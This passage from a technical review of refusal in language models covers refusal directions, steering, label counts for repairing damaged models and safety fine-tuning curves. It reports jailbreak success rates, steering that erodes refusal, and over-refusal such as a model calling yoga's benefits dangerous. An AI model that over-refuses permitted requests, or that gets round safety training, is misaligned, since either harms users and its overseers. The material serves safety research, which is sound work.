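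The two processes may overlap more in some layers than in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B were close around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found almost no overlap at any layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The results may differ because the studies defined the directions differently. *HARC* compared harmful with harmless requests at both positions, so both directions carry information about harm. The multilingual study measured the change in activations that accompanied refusal itself.

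This evidence supports the hopeful view that much of the repair work is reconnecting a distinction the model still has. It doesn't yet prove that view, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

### How many labels a direction needs

Studies use different numbers of requests to fit a direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 32 of each kind in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Llorente-Saguer used 100, Arditi and colleagues 128, and Chua and colleagues 300.

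A short calculation shows what the extra labels buy. Let g be the distance between the true averages of the two groups, and let V be the total variance within each group, summed over all the numbers in an activation. The average of n requests misses its true value by an expected squared distance of V/n. The difference between two such averages therefore has an expected squared error of 2V/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of that error is perpendicular to the true direction, so the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

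cos² ≈ g² / (g² + 2V/n)

If V is 16 times g², this simplifies to n/(n + 32). The factor of 16 is an example, and a developer could estimate the real one from a model's activations.

The last column of the table shows how much these errors matter when the groups overlap. If the variance is spread evenly over 64 dimensions, as assumed here, the true direction has a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

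| Labels of each kind | cos² with true direction | Angle | AUROC if the groups overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 45° | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 30° | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 27° | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 18° | 0.91 |

If the same variance were spread over 4,096 dimensions instead, the separation along the true direction would be 16. Even the estimate from 32 labels would then rank requests almost perfectly, despite being 45° from the true direction. Classifying obvious cases almost perfectly is therefore weak evidence that a study has found the right direction.

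Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, support the 1/n part of this calculation. They prove that the variance of a fitted direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn comparison examples, and they confirm it on images, tables and text. Their proof holds the concept examples fixed. For refusal, this is like collecting more harmless requests but no more harmful ones, which helps only up to a point. With 32 harmful requests and unlimited harmless ones, the squared cosine in the example above would level off at 0.67.

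Under these assumptions, a few hundred labels of each kind are enough to estimate a direction fairly well. Repairing a model is harder because the model must also behave correctly on both sides of the boundary.

### One refusal direction or several

If refusal depends on a single direction, a few refusal examples on one subject might restore it on every subject. But if each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, a repair would need examples of each kind.

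Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal. Adding it to the activations of 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, made them refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for groups of perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all affect refusal, and found groups of up to five directions in every model it tested.

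Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error could explain some of the low cosines. Under the assumptions in the table, two independent estimates of the same direction from 32 requests of each kind would have an expected cosine of only about 0.5, or 0.75 if they used the same harmless requests. But sampling error wouldn't explain why the safety refusals grouped together, apart from refusals based on missing information or abilities.

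Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and found that many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features were specific to certain subjects or styles. Pushing activations along different directions had much more effect on how the models refused than on whether they refused. One direction produced legal or safety warnings, for example, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

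*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also suggests that the decision to refuse has a simple mechanism. In an OLMo model, refusal depended on a single dimension of harm-related information, while moral judgments drew on a much broader set. The researchers tested this causally on only one model.

These findings are compatible if a shared mechanism largely controls whether a model refuses and more specialized features shape the refusal. A modest number of refusal examples could then restore refusal across many subjects. The shared mechanism could also cause the model to refuse harmless requests, particularly if training on harmful and borderline requests moves the weights in similar directions.

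### Steering as a repair

If a damaged model's activations have drifted toward compliance, steering can push them back. It adds a fixed vector, αr, to the activations at one layer each time the model runs, where r is the direction of the push and α is its strength. Steering needs only enough labels to estimate r, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

But standard steering applies the same push to harmless requests. Joad and colleagues tested each of their 11 directions on three models, using 100 requests that should be refused and 100 that should be answered. They chose the requests so that each model initially handled half of each group correctly. At the strengths they report, most directions raised refusal to between 90% and 100% on both groups. Overall accuracy, which started at 50%, stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Those strengths produce close to the maximum effect, and the requests are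 unusually difficult. A gentler push on ordinary traffic would do less damage, but it would still increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, tried to make refusal steering more selective. Their method starts with a standard refusal vector and adjusts its direction, but not its length, to reproduce the steered model's later activations on harmful requests and the original model's on harmless ones.

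The table shows their results for 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that tend to trigger refusals. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates and count every harmful request that a model did not comply with as a refusal.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests answered fully | Harmless requests answered at least partly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 56.3% | 95.3% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
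| with standard steering | 14.1% | 38.4% | 88.4% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| with OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% | 94.3% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 43.7% | 56.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| with standard steering | 15.3% | 39.0% | 51.9% | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| with OPIUM | 20.3% | 41.0% | 54.1% | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Standard steering cut harmful compliance by 18 points on Qwen and 10 on Llama, but both models gave fewer full answers to harmless requests. OPIUM reversed that loss on Qwen and about 40% of it on Llama, but also erased nearly three-quarters of the safety gain on Qwen and half on Llama.

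Based on outright refusals, OPIUM seems to steer the models less strongly rather than more accurately. The threshold, c, lies between the original and the steered values on both models. Separation, d′, hardly changes, and about 320 requests of each kind are too few to establish such small differences reliably. The best evidence of greater accuracy is that Qwen fully answered 5 points more of the harmless requests than it had originally, while complying with fewer harmful ones.

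Steering can also interfere with other adjustments to a model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) steered six models toward traits such as openness and sycophancy. Compliance with harmful requests changed even though none of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. In five of the models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one type of jailbreak. A developer who restores refusal by steering would therefore have to retest refusal after adding any other steering vector.

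Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, changes the model's weights instead. It trains a LoRA add-on so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions, while harmless ones activate neither. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level, and over-refusal fell slightly. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between recognizing harm and refusing without making the model refuse more harmless requests. But HARC and OPIUM both started from undamaged models, so their results don't show how well either method would repair a damaged one.

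### Obvious and borderline requests

Most of the evidence that damaged models still separate harmful from harmless requests comes from easy comparisons. Many studies take harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, which differ in much more than harmfulness. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only the prompts' words reached an AUROC of 0.992 on that comparison, so they drew both kinds of prompt from one dataset. Llorente-Saguer had to strip final punctuation because AdvBench requests end with a period and Alpaca's usually don't.

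Probes can rely on such clues too. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on original requests and on cleaned versions that controlled for phrasing. With one training set, accuracy on AdvBench fell from 100% to 27.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to instruction-like phrasing and to trigger words common in harmful requests. Borderline requests often share both features with harmful ones.

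Cao and colleagues checked for some of these problems. Their main result held when they matched harmful and harmless requests by length, and it held fairly well on *XSTest*'s similar-looking safe and unsafe prompts. On those prompts, models with weakened refusal kept 96% of the original separation at the end of the request, though this figure doesn't show how good the original separation was.

Even before any damage, the models' probes did not fully separate the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset from harmful requests taken from new sources, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.93. At the end of the template, the probes flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests but also 47% to 83% of the harmless prompts. At the end of the request, they flagged only 1% to 6% of the harmless prompts but also only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests. A better threshold could improve either result, but no threshold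 would come close to an accurate boundary where the AUROC is as low as 0.67.

A model can therefore still clearly distinguish bank robbery from arithmetic but lack a usable distinction between a dangerous medical question and a legitimate one. Developers can test for this finer distinction by labeling borderline requests from their own product's subject and fitting a probe to the damaged model's activations. Boundary pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject differ only in what they ask for, give the probe fewer accidental clues to rely on. If the probe can't rank new pairs correctly, developers will probably need labeled examples that teach the model this specific distinction. If it can, fewer examples may be enough, although Cao and colleagues leave open whether the surviving information can be used to restore refusal.

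## What learning theory predicts about the number of labels

A damaged model that still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones may need only a new threshold. If it has lost the ranking too, it has to relearn the whole boundary from the labels. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, predicts about 300 randomly chosen labels for the first case and possibly hundreds of thousands for the second. Both figures depend on assumptions that language models only partly meet, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of repair than for deciding how many labels to collect.

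### Probably approximately correct learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the framework behind these figures, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random examples labeled by a rule it doesn't know and must produce its own rule. In the usual version, the new rule's error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is the share of new requests, drawn from the same source as the examples, on which the two rules disagree. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of new requests.

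A single error target is a poor fit for refusal. If one request in 200 is harmful, a model that answers everything is wrong only 0.5% of the time. But the theory allows separate targets for harmful and harmless requests. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues note in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that their results hold, with minor changes to the proof, when the two kinds of example come from separate sources.

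The number of labels needed depends on how flexible the boundary is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the available boundaries can divide in every possible way. A threshold on a line that labels everything above it harmful has a VC dimension of 1, because it can put one point on either side but can't label the lower of two points harmful and the higher one harmless. A straight line in a plane has a VC dimension of 3, because it can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't divide any four points in all sixteen. In n dimensions, a flat boundary has a VC dimension of n + 1.

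Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that, for a VC dimension of d, any rule that fits all the labels meets the target if their number is at least

max[(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)]

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that, for small ε and δ, no method can guarantee the target with fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) labels, however much computing power it has. This lower bound and the upper bound both grow in proportion to d/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

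The proof of the lower limit uses an example with one very common request and d − 1 rare ones, where the rare ones together make up a share 8ε of all requests. Knowing the right answer to one rare request doesn't help with the others. A learner that has seen at most half of them must guess the rest and gets half of those guesses wrong on average, for an expected error of at least 2ε. Harmless requests could be this hard to learn if they came in many rare types and a model learned each type separately. Real requests are probably more regular. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) shows that limits based on VC dimension can be far too pessimistic, because the distributions that make learning hardest may be too complicated to arise in practice.

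### If only the threshold is missing

Suppose a model assigns every request a harmfulness score, all harmful requests score higher than all harmless ones, and only the cutoff is unknown. Someone labels n random requests, and the learner sets its threshold at the lowest score among those labeled harmful. It then misclassifies only harmful requests that score between the true cutoff and that threshold.

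Now take the band of scores just above the true cutoff that contains a share ε of all requests. If any labeled request falls in this band, the error is at most ε. The chance that all n miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ gives

n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

For 1% error at 95% confidence, the number of labels n is 100 × 3.0, or about 300. The same arithmetic gives the 3/n rule for tests that find no errors. Blumer and colleagues apply this argument to each side of a rectangle, and a threshold is the one-sided case. They also prove that practically any learning problem needs at least 297 random labels to meet this target, so 300 is close to the minimum.

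Their general formula would require about 8,300 labels for the same problem, so a developer who budgeted with it would buy nearly 28 times as many labels as needed.

The learner described above makes all its errors by answering harmful requests. If it put the threshold just above the highest-scoring harmless request instead, all its errors would be over-refusals. Keeping both error rates below 1% takes about 370 labels of each kind for 95% confidence overall. Stricter targets need proportionately more labels. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyzes learners for which a wrong answer carries K times the penalty, and finds that a learner that never abstains has an expected penalty of order Kd/n. If the penalty for an error is ten times as large, such a learner therefore needs about ten times as many labels to reach the same expected penalty.

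*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) describes a real case that resembles a missing threshold. Three chat models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, such as English, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Swahili and Yoruba. A harmfulness direction fitted on the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, but the harmful requests scored lower than in the common languages. Resetting the threshold with one or two labeled requests of each kind often improved classification. Fitting a new direction to the same requests usually worked less well when there were few labels.

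One or two labels can help because the learner can improve without reaching 1% error. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. The best threshold misclassifies 15.9% of each group. If a developer sets the threshold midway between the average scores of b harmful and b harmless requests, it typically misses the best threshold by 1/√(2b) standard deviations. With one label of each kind, a miss of that size raises the average error to 21%. With eight of each, the error is 16.6%, so further labels would add little.

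However, no threshold can fully separate two groups whose scores overlap. In most of the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, the AUROC was above 0.85. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.85 means even the best threshold misclassifies about 23% of each group. Reaching the 1% target would then require a score that separates the groups better.

Resetting a probe's threshold also leaves the model's own refusals unchanged. To change them, Aziz and colleagues had to use their classifier while the model was running, adding the harmfulness direction to requests the classifier flagged and removing it from the others. With 32 labels of each kind, the refusal rate in the rare languages was 54.5 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with 34.1 points higher in the unmodified models. In the fine-tuned models Cao and colleagues studied, the old probe threshold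 still worked at the end of the request, but many of the models answered more harmful requests than before.

### Choosing which requests to label

A developer who can choose which requests to label needs far fewer labels. Using bisection, the developer ranks 300 unlabeled requests by score and labels the middle one. The cutoff must lie below that request if it is harmful and above it if it is harmless. The developer then labels the middle request of the remaining half, and repeats this until only one position for the cutoff is left. Nine labels are enough, because they can distinguish up to 512 positions and the cutoff has 301. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general rule that log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can replace m random ones. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% would take 3,000 random labels but 12 chosen ones.

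Bisection needs every label to be right, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistake among nine labels is 37%. The actual risk is probably higher, because bisection picks requests closer and closer to the cutoff, where people are most likely to disagree. Having three people label each request would bring the total to 27 labels, still far below 300.

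The savings in labels can also disappear when there is no single score to search along. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, gives the example of points around a circle, where a line cuts off a small slice. If the slice contains a share ε of the points and could be anywhere, finding it takes about 1/ε labels, even when the learner chooses which points to label. Once the learner has found one point in the slice, bisection quickly finds the two edges. A developer who suspects that a repaired model over-refuses in some unknown, narrow subject faces a similar search. A single user complaint about a needless refusal could save much of that work.

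A teacher who already knows the cutoff needs even fewer labels than bisection does. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) shows that two examples are enough for any ε, one just below the cutoff and one just above it. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) places them ε/2 to either side of the cutoff. A boundary pair comes close to this in practice, since its two requests differ only in what makes one of them harmful. Two examples can also teach a flat boundary in many dimensions, but only to a learner that puts the boundary exactly halfway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. Another learner could tilt the boundary and still fit both examples.

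Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, avoid this dependence on the learner. Their teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to distinguish the hardest rule to teach from every other rule in the class. They require the examples to work for any learner that chooses a rule fitting them, so that teacher and learner can't agree on a code. Valiant also worried that a carefully chosen sequence of examples could encode the answer.

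Zhang and colleagues chose the example for their one-example repair with an optimization method whose target included the original model's answers to harmful requests. Their result is therefore evidence about how many labels are needed when a well-informed teacher chooses them, and it can't be compared directly with the 300 random labels.

Goldman and Kearns also describe a class of rules that is easy to learn approximately but hard to teach exactly. In a refusal version, requests cover 100 subjects, and the model must either answer on all of them or refuse on exactly one. These 101 possible rules have a VC dimension of 1. Teaching a rule that refuses one subject takes a single example, a refusal on that subject. Teaching the rule that answers everything takes 100 examples, one per subject, because any subject left out could still be the exception.

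The example supports the idea that teaching a model to refuse takes far fewer labels than teaching it to keep answering harmless requests. It probably overstates the difference, because it assumes that an answer on one subject teaches the model nothing about the other 99.

### If the boundary itself is missing

A repair may have to correct the ranking of requests as well as the threshold. The number of labels needed then depends on how many directions the correction can take.

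Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that refusal training may change a model's weights mostly along a few directions. They computed how refusal examples would change the weights of four models and broke the changes down into perpendicular directions. The 20 strongest directions held 86% to 95% of the total squared size of the change. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that a similar low-dimensional subspace held 82% to 89% in three models.

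These are directions in the space of weights, whereas PAC theory counts the dimensions of a boundary between requests. A small change to the weights connects the two. If a repair can move the weights only along 20 known directions, by amounts a₁ to a₂₀, the new refusal score of a request x is approximately

s(x) + a₁g₁(x) + … + a₂₀g₂₀(x)

Here s(x) is the damaged model's score, and each g measures how much moving along one direction would change it. The labels only have to determine 20 numbers, so the boundary has a VC dimension of at most 21. The number of labels needed is therefore roughly proportional to 20/ε, which is 2,000 for 1% error.

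Knowing the 20 directions in advance is a large assumption. Each direction that Zhang and colleagues counted is a pattern across a whole weight matrix. If the patterns are unknown, a rank-20 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 163,000 free parameters. Some of the concentration in a few directions is automatic, because each token in an example contributes only one simple pattern to the change, so a short example can't involve many. The figure of 20 is reasonable for a repair that starts with the right directions, but nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning is limited to them.

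The least favorable case is learning a flat boundary from scratch in all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The number of labels needed then grows with 4,096/ε, where ε is the error rate. For 1% error, this ratio is about 410,000.

| What the labels must supply | 5% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold, from random labels | 60 | 300 |
| A threshold, from labels chosen by bisection | 6 | 9 |
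| A threshold, from a teacher who knows it | 2 | 2 |
| A boundary in 20 known directions | 400 | 2,000 |
| A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions | 82,000 | 410,000 |

The first row is for 95% confidence. The last two rows omit constants and logarithms, so their values are mainly useful relative to each other. For 1% error at 99% confidence, the theorems imply that the number of labels required is between 456 and 174,000 for a VC dimension of 21, and between 12,800 and 34 million in 4,096 dimensions.

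A wide margin can make the number of dimensions irrelevant. The classic result concerns the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that starts with all its weights w at zero. Whenever it misclassifies an example x, it adds x to w if the right label is harmful and subtracts x if it is harmless. Suppose no example is longer than R, and some boundary through the origin leaves a gap of at least γ on both sides. Each correction then moves w at least γ further in the right direction, but adds at most R² to its squared length. After M corrections, Mγ can't exceed the length of w, which is at most R√M, so

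M ≤ (R/γ)²

*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) traces this result to Novikoff in 1962. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that it doesn't depend on the dimension of the data. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) converts it into an error rate of order (R/γ)²/n after n labels. The margin therefore gives a lower estimate than the 4,096 dimensions if γ is more than R/64. If γ is R/10, the number of labels needed for an error rate of ε scales as 100/ε, which is 10,000 for 1% error. Including the constants raises this to about 30,000.

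The number of labels required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. Requests about killing a person and killing a computer process may be much closer together in a model's activations than requests about robbing a bank and solving an arithmetic problem. Estimating the number of labels from the margin on obvious requests would therefore give far too low a figure for borderline ones.

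The perceptron result can also be adapted to a learner that doesn't start from zero. Let w₀ be its starting weights and w* a set of weights that classifies every example correctly, scaled so that the closest example scores 1 or −1. With a step size of 1/R², each correction reduces the squared distance to w* by at least 1/R², so the number of corrections is at most

R² × (distance from w₀ to w*)²

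Starting from zero gives (R/γ)² again. If the damage has left the learner only a tenth as far from w* as zero is, the maximum number of corrections falls by a factor of 100, for example from 4,096 to 41. This is a theoretical reason to expect restoring a refusal boundary to take fewer examples than installing one. But the calculation applies to a linear classifier, and a language model's weights affect its refusals in a much more complicated way.

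### When people disagree about the labels

The estimates so far assume that some boundary in the class fits every label. When none does, because labelers disagree or the true boundary has a different shape, the goal is an error rate within ε of the best boundary in the class. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets out the standard results, in which the number of labels grows with d/ε² instead of d/ε. With d = 20 directions and ε = 1%, that is 200,000 labels instead of 2,000.

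The square arises because small majorities are hard to detect. Suppose labelers call a type of request harmful 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten points, so most of the sample could easily call it harmless. It takes nearly 400 labels to reduce the margin to five points. If the majority were 52.5% instead, it would take four times as many. The requirement is lower when labelers rarely disagree, as in the analysis by Blumer and colleagues.

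People seem to disagree more often about harmless labels than harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues' experts rejected 9% of the harmful labels and 35% of the harmless ones. If the rejected labels were independent random mistakes at a rate η, the useful signal in each label would be multiplied by 1 − 2η, and the same precision would require 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That is about 1.5 times as many for harmful labels and 11 times as many for harmless ones, so one harmful label would be about as informative as seven harmless ones.

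Many of the objections reflected a stricter view of what counts as harmful, so they weren't random. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would repeat that disagreement, and a clearer written policy would probably help more.

### When the examples come from the wrong place

PAC guarantees apply only to requests from the same source as the labeled ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 harmless request in 200 is borderline, though the share would be much higher for a computer-security product. A developer who labels 22,000 random harmless requests would then get about 110 borderline ones. A model that refused every borderline request but no other harmless ones would have an over-refusal rate of 0.5%, which is within a 1% target.

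The developer would have to label about 60,000 random harmless requests to get 300 borderline ones. Searching for borderline requests would take a small fraction of that work, but the guarantee would then no longer cover ordinary requests, so the developer would need a separate sample of those to check performance on them.

Chen and colleagues give a formal account of such mismatches for models that learn a new task while also training on safety examples. They define the safety gap as the model's average loss, −log P, on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss. Dₛ and μₛ are the original data's distributions of requests and answers, and D̂ and μ̂ are those of the substitute data that the developer actually uses. For a model that minimizes the task loss plus λ times the loss on the substitute data, they prove that the safety gap is at most of the order of

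1/λ + TV(D̂, Dₛ) + E[TV(μₛ, μ̂)] + E[KL(μₛ‖μ̂)]

E is an average over the original requests. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If half the original safety data were borderline requests and the substitute contained only the other, harmful half, the TV between the two request distributions would be 0.5. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also measures how far apart two distributions are, but it can be infinite.

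The proof divides the gap into three parts. The first is the difference between the model's losses on the original and the substitute data, which is small if the two datasets are similar. The second is how far the model falls short of the best possible fit to the substitute data, which shrinks as λ grows. The third is the difference between the lowest possible losses on the two, which accounts for the KL term.

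The bound doesn't include the number of examples. Making a mismatched dataset ten times larger would not change its TV and KL terms. The bound therefore helps with choosing safety data, but it can't predict how much data a repair needs.

Two of the assumptions fit ordinary training poorly. The proof requires bounded log-probabilities, so no possible answer can have a probability near zero, but the paper states only an upper limit on log P, which any probability satisfies. Safety datasets also usually pair each request with one fixed answer. Taken literally, this gives every other wording a probability of zero, so the KL term is infinite whenever the original data contained a different wording. The bound then puts no limit on how much safety can be lost.

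Chen and colleagues' companion result, about performance on the new task, can't predict over-refusal. Its upper bound on the loss of performance adds up conflicts over requests that appear in both the safety data and the task data, so the bound is zero if no request appears in both. That holds only if the model can learn each set of answers without affecting the other. Over-refusal arises because refusals spread to harmless requests that the safety data never contained.

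Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tested whether safety data works better when it resembles a model's original training data. They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the fine-tuning data. In their own method, each model generated safety requests and answers, which they expected to resemble its original training data. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses on four safety tests.

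| Safety data added | OLMo2 | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Generated by the model | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |
| Original data | 0.60 | not public | not public | not public |

Adding BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made three of the four models much less safe than adding no safety data. That supports Chen and colleagues' broad prediction, although the comparison doesn't show whether the requests or the answers caused the drop in safety. The generated data did slightly better than the original on OLMo2, where the bound would favor the original. One possible reason is that Fang and colleagues replaced unsafe answers in the generated data with safe ones and, where possible, made these difficult cases half of the safety sample. Such cases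 usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, so random sampling would have included few of them.

### Comparing the predictions with real repairs

PAC theory greatly overestimates the number of labels needed if every trainable weight counts as a dimension. For a rank-1 LoRA adapter with three million weights, the estimate would be 300 million labels for 1% error. Repair experiments use far fewer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 10 safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

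These counts are also below the 300 random labels for a missing threshold. The threshold formula guarantees only an error below 30% with 10 labels and below 6% with 50. A particular repair can do much better without contradicting the theory, because the guarantee has to cover unlucky samples too. The low counts suggest that the damaged models were not learning a 4,096-dimensional boundary from scratch.

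These results don't show that 10 examples restored the refusal boundary, because a probably approximately correct (PAC) learning target for that boundary would also have to cover over-refusal. *TRACE* (2026) tested its repair method on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and notes that finer judgments about ambiguous requests are still difficult to recover.

Developers can test how the error changes as they add labels, although one experiment can't test a worst-case guarantee. Doubling the labels should roughly halve the remaining error if the labels are consistent, but should reduce the excess error by only about 29% if labelers often disagree. Error that levels off well above zero would suggest overlapping scores or a mismatch between the training examples and the test.

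The perceptron calculation implies that the maximum number of corrections grows with the square of the distance between the damaged model and a good boundary. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a model damaged with 50 times as much data needed only 5 times as many repair examples, but the amount of training data is a poor measure of distance. A better test would repair versions of the model that had drifted by different amounts, measured by how far their harmfulness scores had moved.

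The most useful test of how to choose harmless examples would repair two copies of a model with the same refusal examples and the same number of harmless ones. The first copy's harmless examples would be drawn at random from ordinary requests, and the second's would be borderline requests. If the mismatch argument is right, the second copy should refuse fewer new borderline requests when both comply with harmful requests at the same rate, even if they perform equally well on ordinary requests.

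## How many refusal examples bring refusal back

In studies that varied the number of refusal examples, mostly by mixing them into other training data, the first few hundred examples removed most of the harmful compliance and later ones removed little. Base models, which never learned to refuse, need several hundred examples. Models that already refuse need fewer, and one experiment restored refusal with 10 to 50. Most of the studies that also measured over-refusal found that it rose as harmful compliance fell.

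### Teaching a base model to refuse

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) produced an early version of this curve in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions and write safe answers, most of them refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and trained three base models on the mixtures.

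Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The models' scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA-7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of *XSTest*. A test this small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but over-refusal was clearly common.

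The phrasing of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied more often with harmful instructions than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses the same dataset to study how the wording of the answers affects over-refusal.

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) repeated the procedure and counted harmful answers to 518 prompts. The table shows the counts for the 178 prompts about hate speech separately from those for the other 340.

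| Safety examples | LLaMA-7B, hate speech | LLaMA-7B, other | LLaMA-13B, hate speech | LLaMA-13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 61 | 14 |
| 300 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| 500 | 22 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With 100 examples, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 39% of the hate-speech prompts but only 3% of the others, so the number of examples needed depends on the subject. The larger model needed fewer examples to reach most levels of safety, which fits what *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports.

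Lu and colleagues also tried training the model on harmful answers instead of refusals, rewarding it for moving its predictions away from the words in those answers and from words with similar meanings. With 100 examples, LLaMA-7B gave harmful answers to 5 of the 518 prompts, compared with 80 under the original recipe.

However, the new method did not improve the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues plotted over-refusal against safety at different stages of training, both methods followed the same curve. A method can therefore need fewer examples to reach a given level of safety without reducing over-refusal at that level.

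### Choosing clear refusals from many categories

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the curve at seven sizes, using an enlarged version of Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They compared selecting examples at random, selecting equally from each category of harm, and selecting equally from each category but using only clear refusals, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals.

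This second restriction matters because the dataset also contains refusals of harmless requests and safe answers that aren't refusals. In one example, a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies receives a warning that robbery is illegal. Random selection can include such examples, which teach the model to overrefuse.

The table shows the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench prompts that use jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%. The last column gives an interpolated estimate of how many random examples would produce the same rate as the clear refusals.

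| Examples | Random | Spread over categories | Clear refusals, spread over categories | Random examples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 66 |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 132 |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 204 |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 315 |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 409 |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 788 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% | — |

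Between 100 and 350 random examples, the error fell roughly in proportion to the number of examples, as learning theory predicts for consistent labels. After that, it fell more slowly. Doubling the examples from 500 to 1,000 removed only 1.6 points, less than a fifth of the remaining error. One possible reason is that the training examples were mostly plain requests, while the test used jailbreaks.

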